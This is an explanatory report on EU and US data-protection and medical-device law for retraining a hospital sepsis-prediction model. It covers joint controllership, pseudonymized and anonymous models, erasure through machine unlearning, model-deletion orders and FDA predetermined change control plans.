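Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. When the alarm scores patients, the hospital is the controller and the vendor is its processor. The vendor can remain a processor if it retrains one hospital's copy on that hospital's instructions. If it uses the records to improve its own product, it becomes a controller because it is choosing the purpose itself, even if the contract calls it a processor.

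Two organizations that decide together why and how personal data are processed are joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice found an online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, partly because both gained commercially. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data later. Quarterly retraining looks similar, since the hospital gets a better alarm and the vendor a better product. They are probably joint controllers of the retraining, while the vendor alone is responsible for a new product that it builds afterwards.

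Joint controllers must agree who does what, such as informing patients, but patients can exercise their rights against either of them. In a 2018 case about a Facebook fan page, the EU Court of Justice held that a joint controller need not have access to the data. So in federated learning, a vendor that designs the training and receives only parameter changes from each hospital may still be responsible for what happens to the records there.

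### When coded records are personal data

The GDPR calls data "pseudonymized" if nobody can link them to a person without extra information, such as a key, that is kept separately. For years, regulators tended to treat such data as personal no matter who held them. The Court of Justice took a more flexible view in *EDPS v SRB* on September 4, 2025.

The case arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

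The court held that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. They remain personal for the organization that holds the key, but may not be personal for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people. The duty to tell people about recipients depends on the sender's position when it collects the data, so the agency could not avoid that duty by pointing out that Deloitte had only codes. The judgment concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

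For a university group that receives only coded sepsis records, the ruling could remove most GDPR duties. The vendor is in a weaker position because its software also runs on the hospital's live, identifiable data. The vendor could match a coded record to a patient by the times and values of a few blood tests. Separating the training team from the live system would help but may not be enough, since the same company would still have the means to identify patients. In both cases the hospital needs its own justification for sharing the records and has to tell patients who receives them.

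### When a trained model is anonymous

EU regulators, unlike HHS, have a test for whether a model contains patient data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case from the developer's documentation, which may cover steps to limit the personal data used in training and the results of simulated attacks.

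A sepsis score with a hundred parameters should easily pass the GDPR's test for anonymity, but an image generator that reproduces patients' scans should fail. For a large neural network, the result can change with each update, so the vendor can also use the memorization tests it runs before each release as evidence for EU regulators.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same organization later uses it, the effect of the original breach depends on the circumstances. If another organization deploys it, regulators should ask whether that organization appropriately checked how the developer obtained the data. A hospital that buys the alarm should therefore ask where the training records came from. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect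 later use, including the processing of new patients' data.

Suppose the vendor had no valid exception for using the patient records used to train version 7, and it trains version 8 from version 7's parameters. If version 7 was anonymous, the fault would not carry over to version 8, though regulators could still fine the vendor for the original training. If version 7 was not anonymous, copying its parameters is itself processing of personal data, which the vendor would have to justify.

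### The European Health Data Space

Regulation 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, will let developers access patient records without a deal with each hospital. A developer applies to a national health data access body for a permit, and if it is granted, hospitals must supply the data. The permitted purposes include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices. The regulation bans some other uses, such as setting a person's insurance terms.

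The data stay in a secure computing environment that the access body supervises. They are anonymized unless the applicant shows that it needs pseudonymized records. The sepsis vendor would need them to link a patient's vital signs to a later death. Only non-personal data may leave the environment, so a trained model could leave only if it was anonymous, which in practice means it would have to pass the Board's test.

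Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that decision later. An opt-out applies only to permits issued after it. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more, so the records of a patient who opts out in the second year could remain available under that permit for many years. A long permit would suit a model that needs regular retraining, but whether it provides new records every quarter will depend on how the access bodies word the permit. These bodies have three months to decide on a complete application and can extend that deadline, so a separate application for every update would be too slow.

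The European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on reusing data apply only from March 26, 2029, and for some types, such as genomic data, from 2031. Until then, a vendor has to find its own lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and its own exception under Article 9. Even after the rules apply, a vendor with a data permit will still need a lawful basis under Article 6.

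### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The four changes that matter for retraining were to define personal data by whether the particular organization holding them could identify someone, to confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest, to add an exception for some sensitive data in AI training, and to define scientific research.

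None of this is law as of December 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament is expected to agree on its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that.

The Council has already rejected the new definition of personal data and would add rules on pseudonymization instead, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had said its definition reflected recent case law. In a joint opinion in February, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that it would narrow the concept further than the court had, according to Addleshaw Goddard. In April the Council opposed the clause on AI and legitimate interests, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively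 closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, but its October text includes a version of it.

Supporters of the reform argue that the law is too uncertain for European companies to rely on. EAIF (2026), an industry body for AI start-ups, complains of unclear legal bases for AI development and requirements that differ from country to country. Il Sole 24 Ore argues for writing legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI, because investors otherwise face a risk that foreign competitors do not. It concedes that regulators already accept this basis, so the change would mainly add certainty rather than new freedom.

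Critics think the clause would do much more. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI". The group adds that the safeguards in the Council's text, such as the right to object, only repeat existing law. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the Council's early retreat in March but still calls for the whole proposal to be rejected.

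The clause would change little for hospital records, whatever its effect on chat logs and social media posts, because Article 9 would still apply. The proposed exception for sensitive data would not help either. A text from the Presidency of the Council of the EU would limit it to incidental and residual data, such as a diagnosis that happens to appear in web text, whereas a sepsis dataset is collected specifically for its health data.

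The definition of research could matter more to the vendor. The Commission's version includes "technological development and demonstration" and allows a commercial aim. Parliament's two lead negotiators have since proposed opposing definitions, described in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026). Aura Salla's follows the OECD's broad template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that training and testing AI can be research, and others would exclude it. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on November 27, proposes defining research by its methods instead of its expected contribution to innovation.

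Under a broad definition, a vendor that follows a published protocol when retraining its alarm would have a good claim to the presumption of compatibility. Under Kaljurand's definition, it would probably have to rely on the exception for device quality and safety and pass the compatibility test. Either way, member states could keep their own conditions for health data, so a vendor with customers in ten of them would still have to check ten sets of rules.

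## Removing a patient's data from a trained model

Suppose one of the European hospitals treats a patient for sepsis in March, and in June she asks it to erase her data. By then the vendor has used her record to train version 7 of the alarm and is about to train version 8. The vendor can easily delete the record from its database, but removing the record's influence on version 7 is much harder, and it is unclear whether the law requires this.

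### Erasure under the GDPR, amendment under HIPAA

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, listed in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Four could apply here: the vendor no longer needs the data for its purpose, the patient withdraws consent and nothing else justifies the processing, she successfully objects to the processing, or the processing was unlawful. Retraining seldom relies on consent, so she would usually have to object, which she can do if the legal basis is a public task or legitimate interests. The processing must then stop unless there are compelling grounds that override hers. If retraining did rely on consent, withdrawing it would not make the earlier training unlawful, but the vendor would need another reason to keep the record.

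Five exceptions allow an organization to refuse an erasure request. One covers public health, including the processing that Article 9 allows for care and for the quality of medical devices, so a vendor that relies on the device-quality provision can argue for keeping the data. Another covers scientific research, but only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one record out of 400,000 admissions would not do that, but repeating a long training run after every request might, so the research exception is a better defence for keeping a trained model than for keeping the stored record.

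In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how 764 organizations handle erasure requests. The EDPB reports that some misapplied the exceptions, had trouble deleting data from back-ups, or used weak anonymization instead of deleting data. A vendor that strips the name from a sepsis record and keeps training on it could be making the last of these mistakes.

HIPAA gives patients no right to erasure. Under section 164.526, they can ask a hospital to amend a record, but the hospital may refuse if the record is accurate and complete. If it agrees, it normally adds a correction and leaves the original entry in place. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform contractors that hold the data and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. If an amendment shows that a patient recorded as having sepsis did not have it, the vendor has trained on a false label and should correct it before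 the next run. Patients can also revoke a research authorization in writing, but this does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it.

### Stored records, future training and current parameters

An erasure request can affect the stored dataset, future training and the current model, and each requires different work.

The hospital usually keeps the patient's chart, because national law requires it to. In Germany, for example, doctors must keep treatment records for ten years. These laws don't require the vendor to keep its training copy. If the hospital erases data that it has shared, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The vendor then has to find every copy, including those in test sets and back-ups. If the records are coded, the hospital has to tell the vendor which code belongs to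 the patient.

If the vendor trains each version from scratch, it can simply leave the record out when it trains version 8. But if it starts version 8 from version 7's parameters, as many developers do to save time, the record still influences version 8, even though nobody trains on it again. When a model learns continuously in this way, each new version starts from parameters that earlier records have influenced.

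According to *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026), it is legally untested whether Article 17 also applies to the current parameters. If the model is not anonymous, there is a strong argument that the right to erasure applies to it, subject to the same exceptions.

The vendor can avoid part of the problem by waiting before it trains. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB suggested waiting a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights while deletion is still easy. It also suggested offering an unconditional opt-out before processing starts, and letting people report memorized data so that the developer can try to remove it. These are optional safeguards for developers that rely on legitimate interests. If the vendor waited one quarter before training the sepsis model, it could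 handle early requests before training, but the training data would be three months older.

### Full retraining and retraining by shards

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The standard of comparison is a model retrained from scratch without those records. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, so two runs on identical data can produce different parameters. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

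e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε

where ε (epsilon) measures how far the two may differ. If ε is 0, the two are statistically indistinguishable. If ε is 0.1, an observer who starts with even odds on whether a model was unlearned or retrained can become at most 52.5% sure after examining it. Many versions of the definition also allow a small probability that the guarantee fails. "Certified" methods come with a mathematical proof that they meet such a bound, but Porter and colleagues note that these proofs mostly cover simple models and remain largely experimental for the deep networks used on scans and complex health records.

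Full retraining necessarily meets the definition. It may take minutes for a small sepsis score, but it can take days or weeks for a large network. A method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) shortens retraining by dividing the training records into groups, or shards, before training. The developer trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' outputs, for example by averaging 20 risk estimates. If a patient asks for erasure, only the model trained on her shard needs retraining, provided all her admissions are in that shard.

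Suppose the vendor uses 20 shards and receives 12 erasure requests in a quarter, each affecting one shard at random. A given shard is unaffected by all 12 with probability (19/20)^12, or about 54%. The vendor should therefore expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.54), or about 9 shards, which takes nearly half the computation of full retraining. With 60 requests, about 19 shards would need retraining, so sharding would save very little. Sharding saves more when the vendor must act on each request as it arrives, because 12 shard retrainings take 60% of the computation of one full retraining, and without sharding the vendor would need 12 full retrainings.

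Slicing saves more time within each shard. The developer adds the shard's records in stages and saves the model's parameters after each stage. To remove a record, the developer restores the last copy saved before that record was added and repeats the later stages without it. If each stage covers a quarter's data, removing a record added last quarter takes little work, but removing one added three years ago means repeating three years of training. The developer must also delete the saved copies trained on the removed record.

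Sharding gives each model less data to learn from. Forty hospitals with 300 sepsis cases each a year supply 12,000 cases, which is 600 per shard if there are 20 shards. That may be enough for common kinds of sepsis, but if only 40 of the 12,000 cases follow an organ transplant, each shard has about two of them.

Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters instead of retraining. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the model's errors on the unwanted records. SCRUB trains a "student" copy to match the original model on the records to keep and to differ from it on those to remove. Neither guarantees that the result matches a retrained model, so researchers have to test for traces of the removed records.

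### Tests on medical data

The usual test of removal is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's output to infer whether a given record was in its training data. An attack that does no better than guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

*Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* (Chen, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) applied six approximate methods to a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one. The table gives results for later patients at the Oxford hospitals whose data trained the model.

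| | AUROC | Membership attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.880 | not reported |
| 1% of records removed, full retraining | 0.876 | 0.521 |
| 1% removed, approximate methods | 0.869–0.879 | 0.726–0.801 |
| 10% removed, full retraining | 0.875 | 0.511 |
| 10% removed, approximate methods | 0.799–0.862 | 0.512–0.534 |

Full retraining did well at both keeping the model accurate and removing traces of the deleted patients. The approximate methods either kept the model accurate but left clear traces, or hid the traces but made the model less accurate. The traces were strongest when only 1% of the training set was removed. That is the case closest to an individual erasure request, though even 1% was hundreds of patients.

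Removal also changed how evenly the model worked across ethnic groups. At the Portsmouth hospitals, the standard deviation of sensitivity between groups was 0.087 for the original model. Removing 10% of the records raised it to 0.112 with full retraining and 0.148 with gradient ascent, but lowered it to 0.055 with the method Chen and colleagues designed to limit such differences. Average accuracy would not reveal these changes, so a vendor needs to check each group after a deletion.

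A model can also stay accurate because the removal failed. *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to remove 128 records from language models that predict ten common diagnoses from intensive-care notes. On one model, gradient ascent alone cut the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.60 to 0.06, which would make the model useless. SCRUB kept the score at 0.62 on new patients. But on the records it was supposed to remove, the SCRUB version scored 0.65, slightly above the original model's 0.64, while the retrained model scored 0.60. The membership test could not show whether SCRUB had worked, because it could barely detect those records in the original model either.

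The result of a removal test also depends on the attack used. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared 12 methods for removing a hospital's data, a diagnosis or individual samples from models trained by federated learning. Most ran at least ten times faster than full retraining. On images of blood cells, a simple membership attack found almost nothing, but a stronger one, calibrated against retrained models, found traces of the removed data after four of the methods. Accuracy on the removed data is a poor measure of whether their influence is gone. In a test on outlining bowel polyps, a model retrained without one simulated hospital's images still outlined polyps in those images almost as well as before, with an overlap score of 0.557 compared with 0.570.

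Failing a membership test proves that removal was incomplete, but a model may pass only because the attack was weak. The vendor's best evidence is a log that lists the records used in each version and shows that the vendor trained the new version from scratch, or from a copy saved before the patient's record was added. Porter and colleagues argue that approximate methods may be inadequate when a patient has withdrawn consent, and recommend full retraining for small models and, where practical, for high-risk ones. Full retraining would add little cost for a sepsis alarm that the vendor already retrains every quarter.

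### The unlearned model as a new device version

Device law treats an unlearned model as a changed product. Its outputs differ, if only slightly, so the vendor must test it and work out whether the change needs a regulator's permission. Porter and colleagues recommend handling unlearning like any other clinical update, with preset limits on lost accuracy, checks on subgroups and a plan for returning to the previous version. Returning to the previous version is a problem after an erasure request, because that version still reflects the patient's data.

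The deadlines conflict as well. The GDPR gives an organization one month to respond to a request, plus two more if the request is complex or there are many. Three months is just long enough to include the deletion in the next quarterly update, but not if a regulator then takes six months to review the new version. Until the review ends, the vendor must either leave version 7 in use or switch off an alarm that flags about 20 sepsis cases a month at each hospital. The public health exception gives the vendor a reasonable argument for leaving version 7 in use until the replacement is ready, though no court appears to have decided the point.

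Makers also have to keep records of old versions. The international standard ISO 13485, which has been part of the FDA's quality rules since February 2026, requires them to keep records for at least the device's lifetime, and no less than two years after release. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 for implants. If a patient dies after version 7 failed to raise an alarm, investigators may need to run that version again. González and colleagues recommend that makers be able to reproduce any output from its inputs and the product version.

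The maker can reproduce an alarm without keeping the records of everyone in the training set. It needs the parameters of the model version that raised the alarm and the data of the patient assessed. It can usually document a training set by its sources, dates, size and test results without keeping each record. Rerunning the training in full would require the records, so the maker may have to give up that ability after an erasure.

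If version 7's parameters are themselves personal data, the vendor needs an exception to archive them. Article 17 has one for legal obligations under EU or member state law, so European device rules can justify keeping the archive but the FDA's rules cannot. Another exception covers legal claims, such as a lawsuit over a missed case. Under either exception, the vendor should use the archive only for investigations and never start a new version from it.

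### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators can also order a company to delete a model if the company obtained the training data unlawfully. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024) explains that EU data protection authorities can require a company to erase an entire dataset or the model itself, depending on whether that is proportionate and whether the company could retrain.

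In the United States, such orders have come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2021 it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models. A year later it settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had collected children's data, including their weight and food intake, without parents' permission. The company had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

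A company that the FTC has not accused of anything may also delete data and the models trained on it. In March 2026 the dating site OkCupid settled FTC allegations that it had shared users' data despite its privacy promises. The order bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Clarifai, the AI company that received the data, then confirmed that it had deleted about three million photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports.

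None of these products was a hospital device, but the wording of the orders would matter to a company that makes one. A commentary on JD Supra points out that the Kurbo order covers models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. The order makes an exception for material that the company must keep for reasons such as legal obligations. Under the same wording, if one of 40 hospitals had shared its records unlawfully, a vendor would have to delete version 7 of a sepsis model trained on all 40 hospitals' data. The vendor would also have to delete version 8 if it had started training that version from version 7's parameters, but not if it had trained version 8 from scratch on the other 39 hospitals' records.

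## Which updates need a new FDA review

US law does not always require a new FDA review when the maker of the sepsis alarm retrains it, whether to remove records or to add new ones. The maker first judges how much the change matters, and it can also ask the FDA to authorize a set of changes in advance.

### The default rule

For devices cleared through a 510(k), 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new submission for a major change in intended use or for a change that, in the wording the FDA quotes in its guidance, "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Because of the word "could", the maker has to decide before it knows how the change will perform in practice. The requirement applies to updates that might greatly improve sensitivity as well as those that might reduce it.

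Section 814.39, which covers high-risk devices with premarket approval (PMA), is stricter. It requires manufacturers to file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

The maker first decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). The FDA's list of changes that need one includes those that significantly affect a device's clinical functionality or performance specifications. If the maker concludes that a change falls below the threshold, it documents the change and releases it. Correcting a spelling mistake on the alarm's screen clearly falls below it. Retraining is much harder to call minor, because nobody can tell from the training code which patients the new version will miss.

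A maker cannot amend an existing 510(k), so it has to file another one. A shorter form, the Special 510(k), may be enough if the change affects neither the intended use nor the fundamental technology. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through a 510(k) in 2024 used the Special form. The median time from submission to clearance for all 159 was 151 days. At that pace, a version of the sepsis alarm submitted at the end of March would reach the wards at the end of August.

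### Authorization in advance

Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, gave the FDA express power to authorize the predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) it had proposed in 2019. A maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with its plan. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added the same exception to sections 807.81 and 814.39 of the agency's regulations.

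Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA may also attach conditions, such as labelling, performance requirements for each change, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

Section 515C also requires a competitor whose 510(k) cites an older device with a PCCP, called the predicate, to compare its product with the version the FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. A competitor of the sepsis alarm would therefore have to compare its product with version 1, even if every hospital now used version 8. Otherwise, a version the FDA had never examined could become the standard for other products. The rule matters because many AI devices now have AI predicates. Almarie and colleagues found that 91 of the 141 different primary predicates for the devices cleared in 2024 were AI devices.

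### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025). The August version also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from it has to persuade the FDA's reviewers that its approach complies with the law.

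**Description of modifications.** In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. Suitable changes include:

- better performance from retraining on the same type of input
- new sources of an input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or a few new inputs, such as age
- better performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

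In a predetermined change control plan, "improving the model with new data" would be too vague, because no test could show whether the maker had kept to it. The FDA also expects most changes to a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, to be unsuitable for such a plan, because they are hard to assess in advance.

The description should state how often updates will happen and whether they are manual, with a person involved, or automatic, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests makers set limits on how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency before filing.

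A maker also has to distinguish global updates, which are the same for every customer, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. For local updates, it should explain which local conditions justify a change.

**Modification protocol.** This part sets out how the maker will produce, test and release each change. It has four components:

- *Data management* covers how the maker will collect and label new records, when newer records will replace older ones, and how it will keep the test records away from its developers. The test records should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data.
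- *Retraining* covers what triggers a new round, such as a date, a number of new records or a sign of drift, and which parts of the model may change. The maker should justify any change to the model's architecture.
- *Performance evaluation* covers the tests and the pass marks. The maker should compare each new version with both the latest version and the original. If it compared only with the latest, a model could lose a little sensitivity at every update and still pass each time.
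- *Update procedures* cover how the maker will release the new version, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the maker has a plan for going back to the previous version.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device, then those of all the changes together. Two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Suppose the sepsis alarm starts accepting results from a new blood analyser, and the first hospitals to buy one are large and have very sick patients. If the model is then retrained, it might treat the new analyser's slightly higher readings as a sign of sepsis.

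### A plan for the sepsis alarm

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is the intensive-care alarm from its 2019 paper. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. A short plan for the sepsis alarm could follow the same pattern.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Modifications | (1) Retrain on newer records, with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms in adult inpatients. (2) Accept results from new blood analysers that meet a stated accuracy. |
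| Type and frequency | Manual and global, with at most four releases a year. |
| Data management | Two clinicians who cannot see the alarm's output label each admission, using a fixed definition of sepsis. Test records come from eight hospitals that supply no training data. |
| Retraining | Once a quarter. The parameters may change, but the architecture, the inputs and the alarm threshold may not. |
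| Performance evaluation | After retraining, false alarms must be significantly lower than in the version in use. Sensitivity must be statistically within 3 percentage points of the original 80%, with separate limits for surgical patients and for age, sex and ethnic groups. For a new analyser, performance must match that on existing ones. |
| Update procedures | Hospitals receive new labelling and release notes with each version. The maker checks sensitivity every month across all hospitals and restores the previous version if it falls below 75%. |
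| Impact assessment | The main risks are missed sepsis after surgery, alarms that behave differently from what staff expect, and errors from mixing old and new analysers. |

Here is how five possible updates would compare with this plan.

| Update | Inside the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains on the second quarter's records, and the new version passes every test. | Yes | It is modification 1. |
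| A hospital buys a new analyser that meets the stated accuracy, and the alarm works equally well with it. | Yes | It is modification 2. |
| The maker labels new records using a revised definition of sepsis. | No | The protocol fixes the definition. |
| One hospital wants a lower alarm threshold on its cancer ward. | No | The plan fixes the threshold and allows only global changes. |
| A retrained version can warn of sepsis hours before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. | No | It is a new claim, and the plan has no test for it. |

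Two FDA examples support the answers on the revised definition and the early warning. In the first, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. In the second, the intensive-care alarm turns out to predict instability before it starts, and the maker needs a new submission to claim this.

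The default rule applies to any update outside the plan, so a trivial update still needs no submission. Lowering the alarm threshold on a cancer ward is not trivial, because it changes which patients trigger an alarm.

Removing a patient's record after an erasure request would normally fall within the plan if the maker does it during a quarterly retraining and the new version passes the tests. An extra release between quarters could exceed the limit of four a year, so a maker that expects such requests should mention them in its plan. Planning is harder if the device depends on an outside supplier's model, because the supplier chooses when to change it.

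### When an update fails its tests

If a new version misses a pass mark, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release the version. The maker may test again only if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for instance because a file of test records was corrupted. This exception is reasonable, but a maker that looks for faults only after bad results will sometimes pass a poor version by luck.

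The maker can then retrain again, file a new submission for the failed version, or do nothing, since it has no duty to carry out the changes in its plan. But if it releases the failed version anyway, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

Keeping the old version in use is sometimes less safe than updating it. If drift has lowered the alarm's sensitivity to 72% and a retrained version reaches 76%, the new version would find four more of every 100 sepsis patients but fail the plan above, which requires at least 77%. The maker could avoid this by retesting the original version on current patients and using that result as the baseline. However, the required sensitivity would then fall along with the original version's performance, so the plan would no longer guarantee any particular level. A sensible compromise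 would require each update to improve on the version in use and meet a lower fixed minimum.

### Records, labels and changes to the plan

For an update under a PCCP, the maker has to produce the same evidence it would have submitted without one, but it keeps that evidence in its own quality records, and the FDA does not review it before release. If the maker later files a submission for another change, it should summarize the updates made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. The maker's own procedures therefore matter more than usual. The FDA must refuse a plan for a PMA device if the manufacturing does not meet the agency's quality rules, and it can withhold a 510(k) clearance if poor compliance could pose a serious risk to health.

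The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has a PCCP and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should give the current performance, describe the data behind the change and explain how users will learn about the change. It should not describe changes that the maker has not yet released, since a doctor could mistake them for current features. The agency also recommends that its public summary of the device include the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, apart from trade secrets.

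The FDA's authorization letter lists the plan's title and version number. The agency treats the plan as part of the device's technology, so changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If the sepsis alarm's maker wanted six releases a year instead of four, it would probably have to file one. The review would focus on the change, and a Special 510(k) may be enough. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorized.

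### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, lung-disease software made by IMVARIA, is one of the few devices with a published account of an update under a PCCP. It estimates from a CT scan whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis or one of the more than 200 other diseases that can look similar. The FDA authorized version 1 and its PCCP through the De Novo route. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If any of these are missing, the software uses version 1.

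*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* tested both versions of the software on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Specialists had agreed on each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 284 patients. Version 2 had to detect IPF in more than 30% of the patients who had it (sensitivity) and rule it out in more than 80% of those who didn't (specificity). It also had to score no more than 10 percentage points below version 1 on either measure.

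| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

The device is intended for thin-slice scans, which are more detailed. Version 2 passed, but the gains were small. Among all 300 patients, it found three more cases of IPF and raised three fewer false alarms than version 1. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Chance could easily produce that split. The study, whose authors include IMVARIA staff, therefore gives good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, which is all the plan required, but only weak evidence that it is better.

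The study also illustrates why the FDA wants makers to test on separate sites. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 67% on its developers' validation data but 41% on these 300 patients, though differences in scan quality may explain part of the gap.

Fibresolve shows that a PCCP can cover a substantial redesign, including new inputs, but the device did not learn from the patients it serves. IMVARIA trained the new network on the same group of patients as version 1, and the test patients came from registries and trials that collected their data between 2005 and 2018. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a PCCP can help a model keep up with drift.

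### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues found a PCCP in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. US companies made 17 of the 28. The true number could be slightly higher, because a summary may omit a plan.

The low figure partly reflects timing. The FDA finalized its guidance only in December 2024, and the median review took 162 days, so makers filed nearly all of these submissions when only a 2023 draft was available. But the study Eglovitch reported in May 2026 also found low use, which suggests that timing is not the whole explanation. Almarie and colleagues suspect that makers are unsure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice.

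Another possible reason is that few makers retrain their devices. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2024) found that fewer than 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices reported an update by retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims. The count leaves out unreported retraining, but the difference is large. It suggests that makers are more willing to go through a review for a feature they can sell than for maintenance. A PCCP should make maintenance cheaper, but nobody seems to have published a count of the updates released under one.

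### Planned changes and open-ended learning

The main criticism of PCCPs is that they authorize only changes the maker foresaw, while drift is often unexpected. Suppose a new virus produces symptoms like those of sepsis, and doctors discover a blood marker that distinguishes the two. The sepsis alarm's plan would let the maker retrain on the existing inputs but not add the marker. The maker would have to wait for a new review during the months when hospitals most needed the update.

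Congress and the FDA deliberately limited these plans to changes described in advance. Before the FDA authorizes a plan, it must make its usual finding on safety and effectiveness, or on substantial equivalence, for the device and for each modification in the plan. It cannot do so for a change that nobody has described. A plan broad enough to cover whatever a model might learn would leave the decision to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's tests would also be least reliable for unexpected changes, because it wrote them for a different problem.

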